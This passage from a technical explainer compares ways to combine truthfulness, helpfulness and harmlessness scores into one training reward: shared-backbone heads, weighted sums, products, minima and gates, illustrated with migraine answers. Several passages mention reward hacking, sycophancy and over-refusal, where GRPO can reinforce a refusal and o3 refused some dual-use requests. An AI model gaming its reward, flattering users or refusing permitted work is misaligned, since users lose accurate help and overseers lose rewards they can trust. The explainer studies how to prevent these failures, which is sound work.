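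Their evidence on shared neurons is more direct. About half of the important neurons were the same for both qualities, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its harmlessness score by 10 points and its helpfulness score by 4.4, while switching off neurons specific to one quality lowered scores by at most 1.2. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. The two specialists' activations tended to push results on harmlessness tests in opposite directions, as one would expect if the qualities were competing for the same neurons, but showed almost no pattern on helpfulness tests.

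These results come from models far smaller than those developers use today, and the loss from mixing seems to shrink as models get larger. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the mixed SmolLM2 model trailed the average of its two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but Bai and colleagues' results, which cover a much wider range of sizes, also suggest that the loss shrinks.

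### A shared model with one output per quality

The middle option is for the qualities to share the body of the language model (the *backbone*), with a separate small output layer (a *head*) for each quality. The backbone processes the answer once, and every head uses the result. This can take very little compute. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, kept the backbone fixed and trained only the heads, which took under 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

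The heads don't all need labels for the same answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a loss that skips any quality left unlabelled for a given answer, so a designer can combine a truthfulness data set with an unrelated harmlessness one. However, the heads can end up on different scales. *ReWorld* (2026), which applies the idea to video generation, gives the example of one head that ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and another that ranges from 1 to 5. A plain sum would mostly reflect the second. To fix this, *ReWorld* also trains the weighted total on preference pairs, which pulls the heads onto a common scale.

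**Weights that depend on the prompt.** ArmoRM, a well-known early design by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has 19 heads on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. A *gating network* uses the prompt to assign the heads weights that sum to 1. For example, it can give safety a much larger weight for a dangerous prompt than for a mathematics problem. The researchers first trained the heads on ratings, then froze them and trained the gating network on preference pairs.

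Most of the heads correlated with verbosity, which suggests that separate heads do not necessarily measure separate qualities. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference data set.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ArmoRM's design, since it was also trained on eight sets of ratings and ten sets of preference pairs.

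**Training on pairs and ratings together.** Good ratings on separate qualities are scarcer than preference pairs. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses both to train several heads on one backbone. One head learns an overall score from the pairs, the others learn to score attributes such as correctness and verbosity from the ratings, and the two losses are added together. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts.

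Training on preference pairs and attribute ratings together improved both the attribute heads and the overall head. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench after training on 40,000 pairs and the 20,000 ratings of HelpSteer2, compared with 66.0 after training on the ratings alone. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, adding ratings raised the overall head's score from 64.2 to 71.0. The researchers also emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter model beat one ten times larger, but the margin was only 0.2 points (89.0 to 88.8).

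The more important tests used the reward models on prompts unlike their training data. The researchers trained the reward models on one collection of pairs, used them to train policies on prompts from another, and scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement. They also tried *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers to a prompt (here up to 405) and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward rises while the separate model's score falls, that is a sign of reward hacking.

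With the 2-billion-parameter backbone, the jointly trained model beat all its rivals in both policy training and best-of-n sampling. One rival combined the scores of two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes. This pair did well in policy training, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Using a separate model for each quality is therefore only worthwhile if there are enough labels to train each one properly. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the ordinary models no longer showed clear signs of reward hacking, though joint training still did better.

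The theory behind this result assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, rise with overall preference. This assumption is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide. It is much less safe for helpfulness and harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues found to be in tension, so the benefit may not carry over to conflicting objectives.

**Down-weighting uninformative criteria.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked at how to weight ten safety criteria, each with its own head. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters supplied the ratings. The researchers measured the *entropy* of each criterion's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. The more spread out the ratings, the worse the criterion predicted which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one data set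 and −0.84 on another. They therefore set

weight of criterion k = exp(−Hₖ ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all criteria

where Hₖ is the entropy and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly the rule penalizes spread. No extra training is necessary. On RewardBench's safety tests this scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from a single test, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9. That test has only 136 items, so the difference is about 17 answers.

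The rule would be risky for weighting whole channels. Suppose helpfulness ratings are spread evenly over five levels, while 95% of answers get the top harmlessness rating and the rest get the bottom one. The entropies are 1.61 and 0.20, so harmlessness gets a weight of 0.67 and helpfulness 0.33. The weights would be the same even if the helpfulness ratings were perfectly accurate, because entropy measures how much ratings vary, whether the variation comes from noise or from real differences in quality. Within a list of similar safety criteria, where most answers comply, a wide spread is more likely to mean the judge is guessing.

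**Training the heads together or in sequence.** *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The first had a single output. The second trained helpfulness and harmlessness heads, froze them, and then trained a small network to turn their scores into a final one. The third trained the two heads and a final-score head in parallel. GPT-4o labelled the data with both scores and weights that depended on the question.

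| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

These figures are the percentage of pairs ranked in the same order as the labels, counting only pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2. Wen and colleagues attribute the parallel design's lead to the heads learning from one another, and the harmlessness column supports this explanation. The larger gap in the final score may have a simpler cause. The right weights depend on the question, but the last network in the sequential design receives only the two scores. A gating network that takes the prompt as input, as in ArmoRM, might close much of that gap without changing the separate heads.

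The parallel design is harder to audit because its final score comes from a separate head and may not equal a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. GPT-4o also produced all the labels, so any halo effect in its scores would raise these accuracies without improving the reward.

### When to share and when to separate

The main reason to keep outputs separate is to help the designer diagnose problems. If the policy starts to recommend dangerous doses, the designer can check whether the harmlessness score failed to reflect the danger or had too little weight in the total. The designer can also change the weights and rescore old answers without retraining the reward model, although the policy still needs another training run. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) avoids that extra run by putting the heads on the policy,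 so that a developer can shift the balance between qualities while the model is in use.

Sharing a backbone across objectives is useful because labels are scarce and the objectives depend on some of the same features. Checking a dose and judging whether it is dangerous both require some knowledge of medicine, which a shared backbone can learn once from all the data. Automated judges make labels more plentiful but not necessarily more accurate, so training may still need a large set of ordinary pairs to supplement a small set of careful labels. Sharing also takes less compute than running three full models on each answer.

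Neither the case for one mixed model nor the case for separate models is settled for large models. The direct evidence of interference comes from models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the experiments with shared backbones used models of 2 to 8 billion. Only Bai and colleagues used models of up to 52 billion, and they mixed qualities in a single output.

For the migraine designer, a shared backbone with three heads is probably the best starting point. Training can mix qualities that the judge scored separately, as ArmoRM's verbosity problem shows, so the designer can reuse the judge's edited test pairs on the reward model. If changing a true claim to a false one changes the harmlessness score when the danger is the same, the designer can train a separate harmlessness model on the same labels. If the separate model doesn't have this fault, the shared backbone caused it, and harmlessness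 should have its own model. If the fault remains, the labels are the more likely cause, and a separate model won't help.

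## Adding the scores with weights

Whether the three scores come straight from a judge or from the heads of a reward model, training still needs one number per answer. The simplest way to get it is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

reward = w₁ × truthfulness + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × harmlessness

The weights are normally positive and sum to 1. In general, no single policy can maximize every reward at once, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls a weighted sum the dominant practical workaround. Shen and colleagues give the example of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers added a length-based reward to the original reward with an explicit weight.

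### What a weight means

Weights work like prices, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. If a mine produces several minerals, multiplying the kilos of each by its price per kilo and adding the results gives the total value. The ratio of two prices is how much of one mineral makes up for losing a kilo of another. In the same way, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between qualities. With weights of 0.5 for truthfulness and 0.25 for helpfulness, an answer that scores 0.1 lower on truthfulness has to score 0.2 higher on helpfulness to keep the same reward.

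This rate is the same at every level. A fall in harmlessness from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the total score as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even if the first reflects a missing caveat and the second an overdose. Using this rate also assumes that a difference of 0.1 is comparable across channels. Even if it is, the policy may mainly improve whichever reward is easiest to raise.

Truthfulness, unlike minerals, has no market price that could serve as its weight, but a designer can sometimes work out a weight from a requirement. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents, also from 0 to 1. Since progress can add at most 0.25, a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong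 one.

The guarantee doesn't cover smaller differences. An answer with accuracy 0.6 and no retrieval progress gets 0.60, while one with accuracy 0.4 and full progress gets 0.65. The researchers tried several weights on saved attempts (3,840 in the main sample) and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two attempts or changed the sign of an advantage. Any designer with stored scores can do the same before training, and it takes almost no compute.

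A small weight can still have a large effect. If every answer in a GRPO group is equally accurate, only the progress scores differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels their weight. A weight of 0.01 would then give the same advantages as a weight of 0.25.

### The migraine answers under different weights

The table below gives the weighted sums for the four migraine answers: A (persuasive but false), B (mostly accurate), C (a refusal) and D (accurate, with a dangerous dose). The weights are listed in the order truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness.

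| Weights | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.633 | C |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.700 | C |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.700 | A |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.660 | 0.640 | 0.740 | D |
| 0.34, 0.37, 0.29 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.668 | D |

With equal weights, the refusal scores only 0.033 higher than the next-best answer, but GRPO doesn't account for the size of that margin. If these four answers form a group, their advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41, so the update reinforces the refusal as strongly as it would with a larger margin.

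A designer who dislikes the refusals might give helpfulness more weight, and then the persuasive falsehood wins. Taking some weight from harmlessness and giving it to truthfulness puts the dangerous dose first. Answer B, which many people would probably choose, doesn't win in any row, and no other non-negative weights would help. To see why, blend the scores of the other three answers in these proportions:

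0.39 × A + 0.37 × C + 0.24 × D = (0.703, 0.604, 0.706)

B's scores are (0.7, 0.6, 0.7), so the blend is higher on every channel. Any non-negative weights that aren't all zero therefore give the blend a higher total than B. The blend's total is an average of the totals for A, C and D, so at least one of those three also has a higher total than B.

B falls just short. If it scored 0.01 higher on every channel, it could win, but only with a weight on helpfulness between about 0.36 and 0.38. A designer adjusting the weights by trial and error could easily miss that range.

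The drift penalty weakens the effect of the ranking but doesn't change the ranking itself. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy under equal weights refuses 34% of the time, gives A and B 24% each, and gives D 17%. The policy still gives B some of the time, but whatever the weights, at least one of the other three answers gains more from training than B does.

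Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem in the mining example. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If that site holds too little of each mineral, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable of the three.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the general rule for language models. Maximizing a sum of scores with positive weights always leads to a policy that no other policy dominates, but it can only lead to a *supported* policy, which is one that is best for some set of weights. In the migraine example, answer B is unsupported even though none of the other three answers dominates it.

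### Averages and single answers

A policy could also implement the blend of A, C and D by giving the false answer 39% of the time, refusing 37% of the time and recommending the dangerous dose 24% of the time. On all three channels, its average score would be better than that of a policy that always gives B. But a person who takes the dangerous dose doesn't benefit from the refusals other people received.

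A weighted sum can't reflect this difference. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states that the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. So, apart from the drift penalty, the training objective depends only on the policy's average truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. A weighted sum is therefore the right rule only if nothing beyond those averages matters.

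Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that receive several rewards at once, have names for the two ways of judging a policy. *Scalarized expected returns* means averaging each reward and then combining the averages. *Expected scalarized returns* means combining the rewards for each outcome and then averaging the results.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *It's a matter of timescale*. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so it can combine the averages. A patient undergoes a treatment once and cares how that treatment turns out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the same distinction with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, but if the employer fines every late arrival,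 each journey has to be on time.

The two methods always agree for a weighted sum, but they can differ greatly for other rules, such as scoring by the lowest of the three channels.

| Rule | Always B | The blend |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, by either method | 0.667 | 0.671 |
| Lowest channel, after averaging | 0.600 | 0.604 |
| Lowest channel of each answer, then averaged | 0.600 | 0.178 |

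The blend still wins when the non-linear rule applies to the average scores, but loses badly when the rule applies to each answer's scores. A designer who replaces the weighted sum with such a rule therefore also has to decide whether to apply it to the averages or to each answer.

Roijers and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose at random, a mix of supported policies can always match or beat the averages of an unsupported one. A designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring answers like B. The result applies only where random mixing is acceptable, and the survey notes that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may not be. *A Practical Guide* gives the starker example of a dam policy that sometimes opens the gates and drains the whole reservoir above a town. Medical advice is closer to these cases than to video processing.

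A designer may also care about both averages and single answers. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods neglect this possibility. Their example is a company assigning three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in a day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years can each cause harm, so a responsible schedule has to limit all three. With the migraine question, a single dangerous dose matters by itself, while the harm from refusing too often shows up mostly in the overall refusal rate. A rule applied only to single answers or only to averages may not handle both problems.

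### The dispute over a single reward

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider argument about whether one number can express everything we might want an agent to do. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They defined reward as a single number, and wrote that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as different attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case, and thought that solutions to special cases don't usually generalize.

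Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, pointing out that weighted sums can't reach unsupported solutions and that no single number can represent some goals, such as a strict order of priority. They also reversed the argument about generality. A method that handles several rewards also handles one, but not the other way round.

Their other main objection is more practical. Even if some single reward would produce the right behaviour, people may not be able to design it. We may be able to describe a squirrel as maximizing a reward for "survival" without knowing how to build a signal that would make another agent behave like a squirrel. Vamplew and colleagues expect that people will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than to capture everything in one.

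The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be represented by rewards. Theirs is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues any one reward in a rich enough environment, and it could be true even if some goals can't be represented by a scalar reward. The older hypothesis matters more for someone designing a reward for a language model.

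**When a scalar reward exists.** Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions. They start from a person's preferences between gambles over outcomes. A suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is indifference.
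- Transitivity: the preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Independence: if the person prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z doesn't reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

The fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step comes before two different futures. It ensures that each step's reward can depend on that step alone.

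Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose the goal for the migraine answers is to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at 0.5 or above. A policy that always gives B meets the limit and one that always gives D doesn't, so B is better. Now suppose both policies refuse half the time. The mixture of B and C averages 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.85 for harmlessness, while the mixture of D and C averages 0.50 and 0.55. Both now meet the limit, so the mixture of D and C is better because it is more helpful, even though it includes the dangerous doses.

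This could be a defect in scalar rewards, since they can't express the goal, or equally a defect in the goal. A designer who objects to refusals offsetting dangerous doses wants a limit on each answer rather than on the average.

Strict priority violates continuity instead. If a designer would reject even a tiny increase in the chance of a dangerous dose, whatever the gain in helpfulness, then no gamble that trades one for the other can leave the designer indifferent between taking it and declining it.

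Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when a goal ranks policies by their average score on each channel, a single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the averages. Except in trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce a ranking by worst average, by strict priority among the channels, or by the number of thresholds reached. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of several people.

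The standard in this theorem is demanding because the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate chose it because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters too. If the reward only had to make the desired policy the best one, the problem would be almost trivial. For the migraine question, the reward could be 1 for B and 0 for everything else.

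The trivial reward shows that some scalar reward favours the answer we want, but the blend proves that a designer can't write such a reward here as a fixed weighted sum of the channel scores. Writing the trivial reward also requires knowing in advance that B is the best answer, and knowing the best answer to every other prompt. Silver and colleagues have a good case that a suitable scalar reward exists, and Vamplew and colleagues have a good case against assuming that a designer can write it as a fixed weighted sum.

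Non-linear rules applied to each answer lie between the two. For example, scoring each answer by its lowest channel gives B 0.6 and the other three answers at most 0.3. This score is still a single number, and ordinary training can use it because the judge scores the finished answer. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't exclude such rules, because it concerns rules applied to averages.

A designer can check before training whether a weighted sum will work. Roijers and colleagues note that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between real alternatives. So the designer can show colleagues scored answers and ask which they prefer, rather than asking how much truthfulness is worth. The designer can then use linear programming, a standard calculation, to check whether any weights reproduce those choices. If people prefer B to each of A, C and D, the calculation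 will show that no such weights exist, and the designer will know to try another kind of rule.

### An early comparison of combining rules

The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF; Williams, 2024), an early experiment on language models, compared seven ways of combining scores. Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He trained a separate preference model for each principle, then used their combined scores to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO developed.

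The rules included a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and the geometric mean. Williams chose the weights for the sum by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict people's choices in a preference data set.

GPT-4-Turbo judged answers from models trained with any of the seven rules to be much better than answers from models trained with a single preference model. The differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. In 4,238 comparisons, human raters also preferred, by a large margin, the Llama-2-7B trained with separate principles and a weighted sum to the one trained with a single preference model.

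The rule may still matter. Williams compared the policies from different rules only on GPT-2-medium, which was small even for 2024. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, and some of the 12 principles were fairly strongly correlated. When the scores mostly agree, any sensible rule will rank most answers the same way. The rankings differ in cases like the migraine question, where the scores conflict, and an overall win rate could hide a small number of dangerous answers.

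The advantage over a single preference model also shrank as the models got larger, and Williams suggests that the method may be less effective for frontier models. But a Llama-2-7B trained with preference models based on GPT-2-medium did as well with human raters as one trained with a single preference model based on Llama. Splitting the judgment into principles made up for using much smaller preference models.

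Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative fitted weight, which meant that the answers people preferred in the data set were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. Williams could set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. Doing so slightly lowered accuracy on the data set, but might bring the reward closer to what the designer wanted. With a single mixed score, the preference for flattery would have been much harder to find or remove.

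Li and colleagues later tested weights for ten safety criteria and found a modest difference between them. But they compared only weighted sums and measured how well a reward model ranked answers, so their results don't show whether a different kind of rule would produce a better policy. Researchers haven't settled on one kind of rule. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists fixed weights, weights that change during training, penalties for breaking constraints, and rules based on the largest weighted shortfall from a target.

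## Multiplying, gating and constraining the scores

No weighted sum ranks migraine answer B first, but several simple rules do. Each applies to one answer at a time.

- Product: truthfulness × helpfulness × harmlessness.
- Minimum: the lowest of the three scores.
- Gate: the helpfulness score if truthfulness and harmlessness are both at least 0.5, and zero otherwise.

The table gives each answer's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

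| Answer | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (persuasive, false) | 0.216 (+0.50) | 0.3 (+0.12) | 0 (−0.70) |
| B (mostly accurate) | 0.294 (+1.39) | 0.6 (+1.59) | 0.6 (+1.71) |
| C (refusal) | 0.100 (−0.84) | 0.1 (−0.86) | 0.1 (−0.30) |
| D (dangerous dose) | 0.081 (−1.05) | 0.1 (−0.86) | 0 (−0.70) |

All three rules rank B first, so a designer who checks only the top answer would miss that they differ in how they treat A, the persuasive falsehood. Under the product, A scores above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely along with B, whereas under the gate GRPO makes A less likely.

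### Multiplying

When scores are multiplied, the reward responds to proportional changes in each score. Raising D's harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its reward, while raising its truthfulness from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 11%. A high score on one channel therefore can't easily make up for a score near zero on another.

Scores also need a meaningful zero if they are multiplied, and comparable units if they are added. Suppose the judge reports helpfulness out of 10 instead of out of 1. Every product becomes ten times larger, so the ranking and the GRPO advantages stay the same, but the winner under an equal-weight sum changes from the refusal to the persuasive falsehood. Now suppose the judge adds 1 to every helpfulness score. Every sum rises by the same amount, so the ranking by sum doesn't change, but the refusal now has the highest product (1.10, against 0.78 for B).

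Multiplying a channel by a weight therefore doesn't change how responses rank when the scores are multiplied together. To give a channel more influence, the designer has to raise it to a power. A badly chosen power can cause the same problem as a badly chosen weight. For example, if the formula squares helpfulness, A beats B by 0.194 to 0.176.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, interpret the product as a probability. If each score is the probability that people would call the answer good on that quality, and these judgements are independent for any given answer, then the product is the probability that they would call it good on every quality.

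Reward models trained on preference pairs have no natural zero, so the researchers supplied one. For each prompt they chose a reference answer that was just good enough, and computed

σ( r(answer) − r(reference) )

which is the predicted chance that people prefer the answer to the reference. The training reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks answers exactly as their product does. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled answers.

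In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum for both answers. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the new reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. When the researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave better results than raw sums at every strength of the drift penalty they tried.

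A halo effect breaks the independence assumption. If a fluent style raises each of an answer's three scores by 10%, their product rises by 33%.

Taking the logarithm also changes the effect of a zero score. In a plain product, a zero gives an answer the lowest reward, but the policy can still choose that answer. With the drift penalty from the previous section (β = 0.1 and four equally likely answers at the start), the best policy under the plain product gives B 58% of the time, A 27%, C 8% and D 7%. With the logarithm, an answer that scores exactly zero on any channel has a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never gives it.

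Products have other faults:

- They can't tell two wholly unsafe answers apart. If harmlessness is zero for both, both get zero, even if one is vague and the other gives full instructions. If every answer in a GRPO group gets zero, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.
- They can't tell a wholly unsafe answer from a wholly useless one, since a zero on either channel gives the same total.
- They fail with negative scores, which raw reward models often produce. Scores of −2 and −3 multiply to +6, so an answer that is bad in two ways gets a high reward.

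*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards the quality of reasoning steps, avoids zeros by multiplying by factors of the form 1 − λ × (share of bad steps), with λ below 1. If λ is 0.8, no factor can fall below 0.2. This preserves a learning signal but prevents any single fault from ruling out an answer.

The product has had at most a modest advantage in experiments. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained models that read images and text, with separate rewards for deciding whether to think first, for the reasoning and for the final answer. The product beat the average of the three by 3.3 points on MathVision (49.4 to 46.1), 3.1 on LogicVista and 2.3 on MMMU. The researchers found that with an average, a model could make up for poor reasoning by getting the answer right. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), where the sum's weights matched each component's influence in the product, both rules reached about the same accuracy in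 mathematics, the product slightly faster. These tasks have checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts like the one in the migraine question. Williams found no clear advantage for the geometric mean, which ranks answers in the same order as the product.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

The best-known example of multiplying scores is in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It was meant to fix a problem with earlier OpenAI models, which learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. This worked for openly malicious requests but not for *dual-use* ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. The older model o3 could fully answer a neutrally worded technical question but refuse a request for the same information if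 the wording sounded suspicious.

Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It starts with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer:

- The safety score *s* runs from 0 to 1. Full compliance with the content policy earns 1, a severe or definite violation earns 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between.
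- The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn it through *direct helpfulness*, by doing what the user asked, or through *indirect helpfulness*, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives that serve the user's wider goals. A high mark on either is enough.

The reward is

r = h × s

Indirect helpfulness is essential here because it lets the policy earn a high reward when a direct answer would be unsafe. Without it, a refusal would have an *h* near zero and earn no more than a dangerous answer.

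To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini. They used the older method for CE-Refusal and the new one for CE-SafeComplete, and held everything else constant. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit activity. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, and sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

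| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model trained to add alternatives to its refusals therefore gains points almost automatically. But human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new method. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of CE-SafeComplete's answers safe, against 87% of CE-Refusal's, and found CE-SafeComplete more helpful in 53% of comparisons and CE-Refusal in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's,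 and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the controlled pair were equally safe, and CE-SafeComplete was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the method as a whole, including its new supervised examples. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare multiplying *h* and *s* with adding them or using a gate, so the results don't show that multiplying works better. In its summary *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI presents the method as a further step after Rule-Based Rewards, its way of trading off helpfulness and safety for GPT-4.

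The formula also has no separate truthfulness score. If we apply h × s to the migraine answers, the persuasive falsehood gets 0.72 and B gets 0.42. The helpfulness judge in this example is instructed to treat every claim as true, so a designer who borrows OpenAI's formula has to change that instruction or also multiply by truthfulness.

How often the policy declines to answer also depends on how generously the judge scores indirect help, such as referring the user elsewhere. If refusal C included advice to ask a pharmacist, and the judge raised its helpfulness to 0.4, its three-way product would be 0.40 and it would beat B.

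### Taking the lowest score

Under the minimum, an answer's reward depends only on its weakest quality. For B, that is helpfulness, so making B more truthful doesn't raise its reward until its helpfulness improves. The refusal and the dangerous dose both score 0.1, although they fail in different ways.

This rule requires a given score to mean the same thing on every channel. If a severe judge halved all the helpfulness scores, B would fall to 0.3 and tie with A, but the ranking by product wouldn't change. In practice, the channel with the strictest judge could determine most of the rewards.

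The sum, product and minimum belong to one family. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses such a family to combine rewards. With equal weights, it can be written as

reward = ( average of scoreᵖ )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p penalize uneven scores more heavily. In the migraine example, a small decrease in p, from 1 to just below about 0.82, is enough for B to score higher than the refusal.

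### Gates

A gate treats some failures as disqualifying. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one because a weighted sum lets good marks on additional criteria offset failures on essential ones. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if an answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a set of yes-or-no checks against reward hacking, so failing any check makes the reward zero.

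The score given to a failed answer matters as much as the threshold. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) gives zero to advice that would seriously harm a business. Other advice scores the fraction of ten quality criteria it meets, minus a small penalty for overlong reasoning. Output that a program can't parse gets −0.5, so harmful advice in the correct format scores higher than good advice in a broken format.

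*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) gives −1 to answers with fatal errors, such as fabricated facts, so they score below an answer that is valid but worthless. In GRPO, however, a harsher penalty can end up reinforcing a refusal. If the two failed migraine answers get −1 instead of 0, the group's mean drops to −0.33 and the refusal's advantage rises from −0.30 to +0.61, so GRPO reinforces the refusal even though its own score hasn't changed.

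*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) applies its gate separately from the reward. It discards a group of answers when all of them fail the basic requirements, and trains on the remaining groups with a separate reward. Adding the same judgements to the reward instead gave worse results on a medical task and a text-revision task. On the revision task, the model also learned to leave the text unchanged.

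With a gate, a small improvement that crosses the threshold brings the full gated reward, and further improvement on that channel adds nothing. Noise in the score therefore matters most near the threshold. If a judge's harmlessness score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that averages 0.45 will pass a gate at 0.5 in about 31% of runs.

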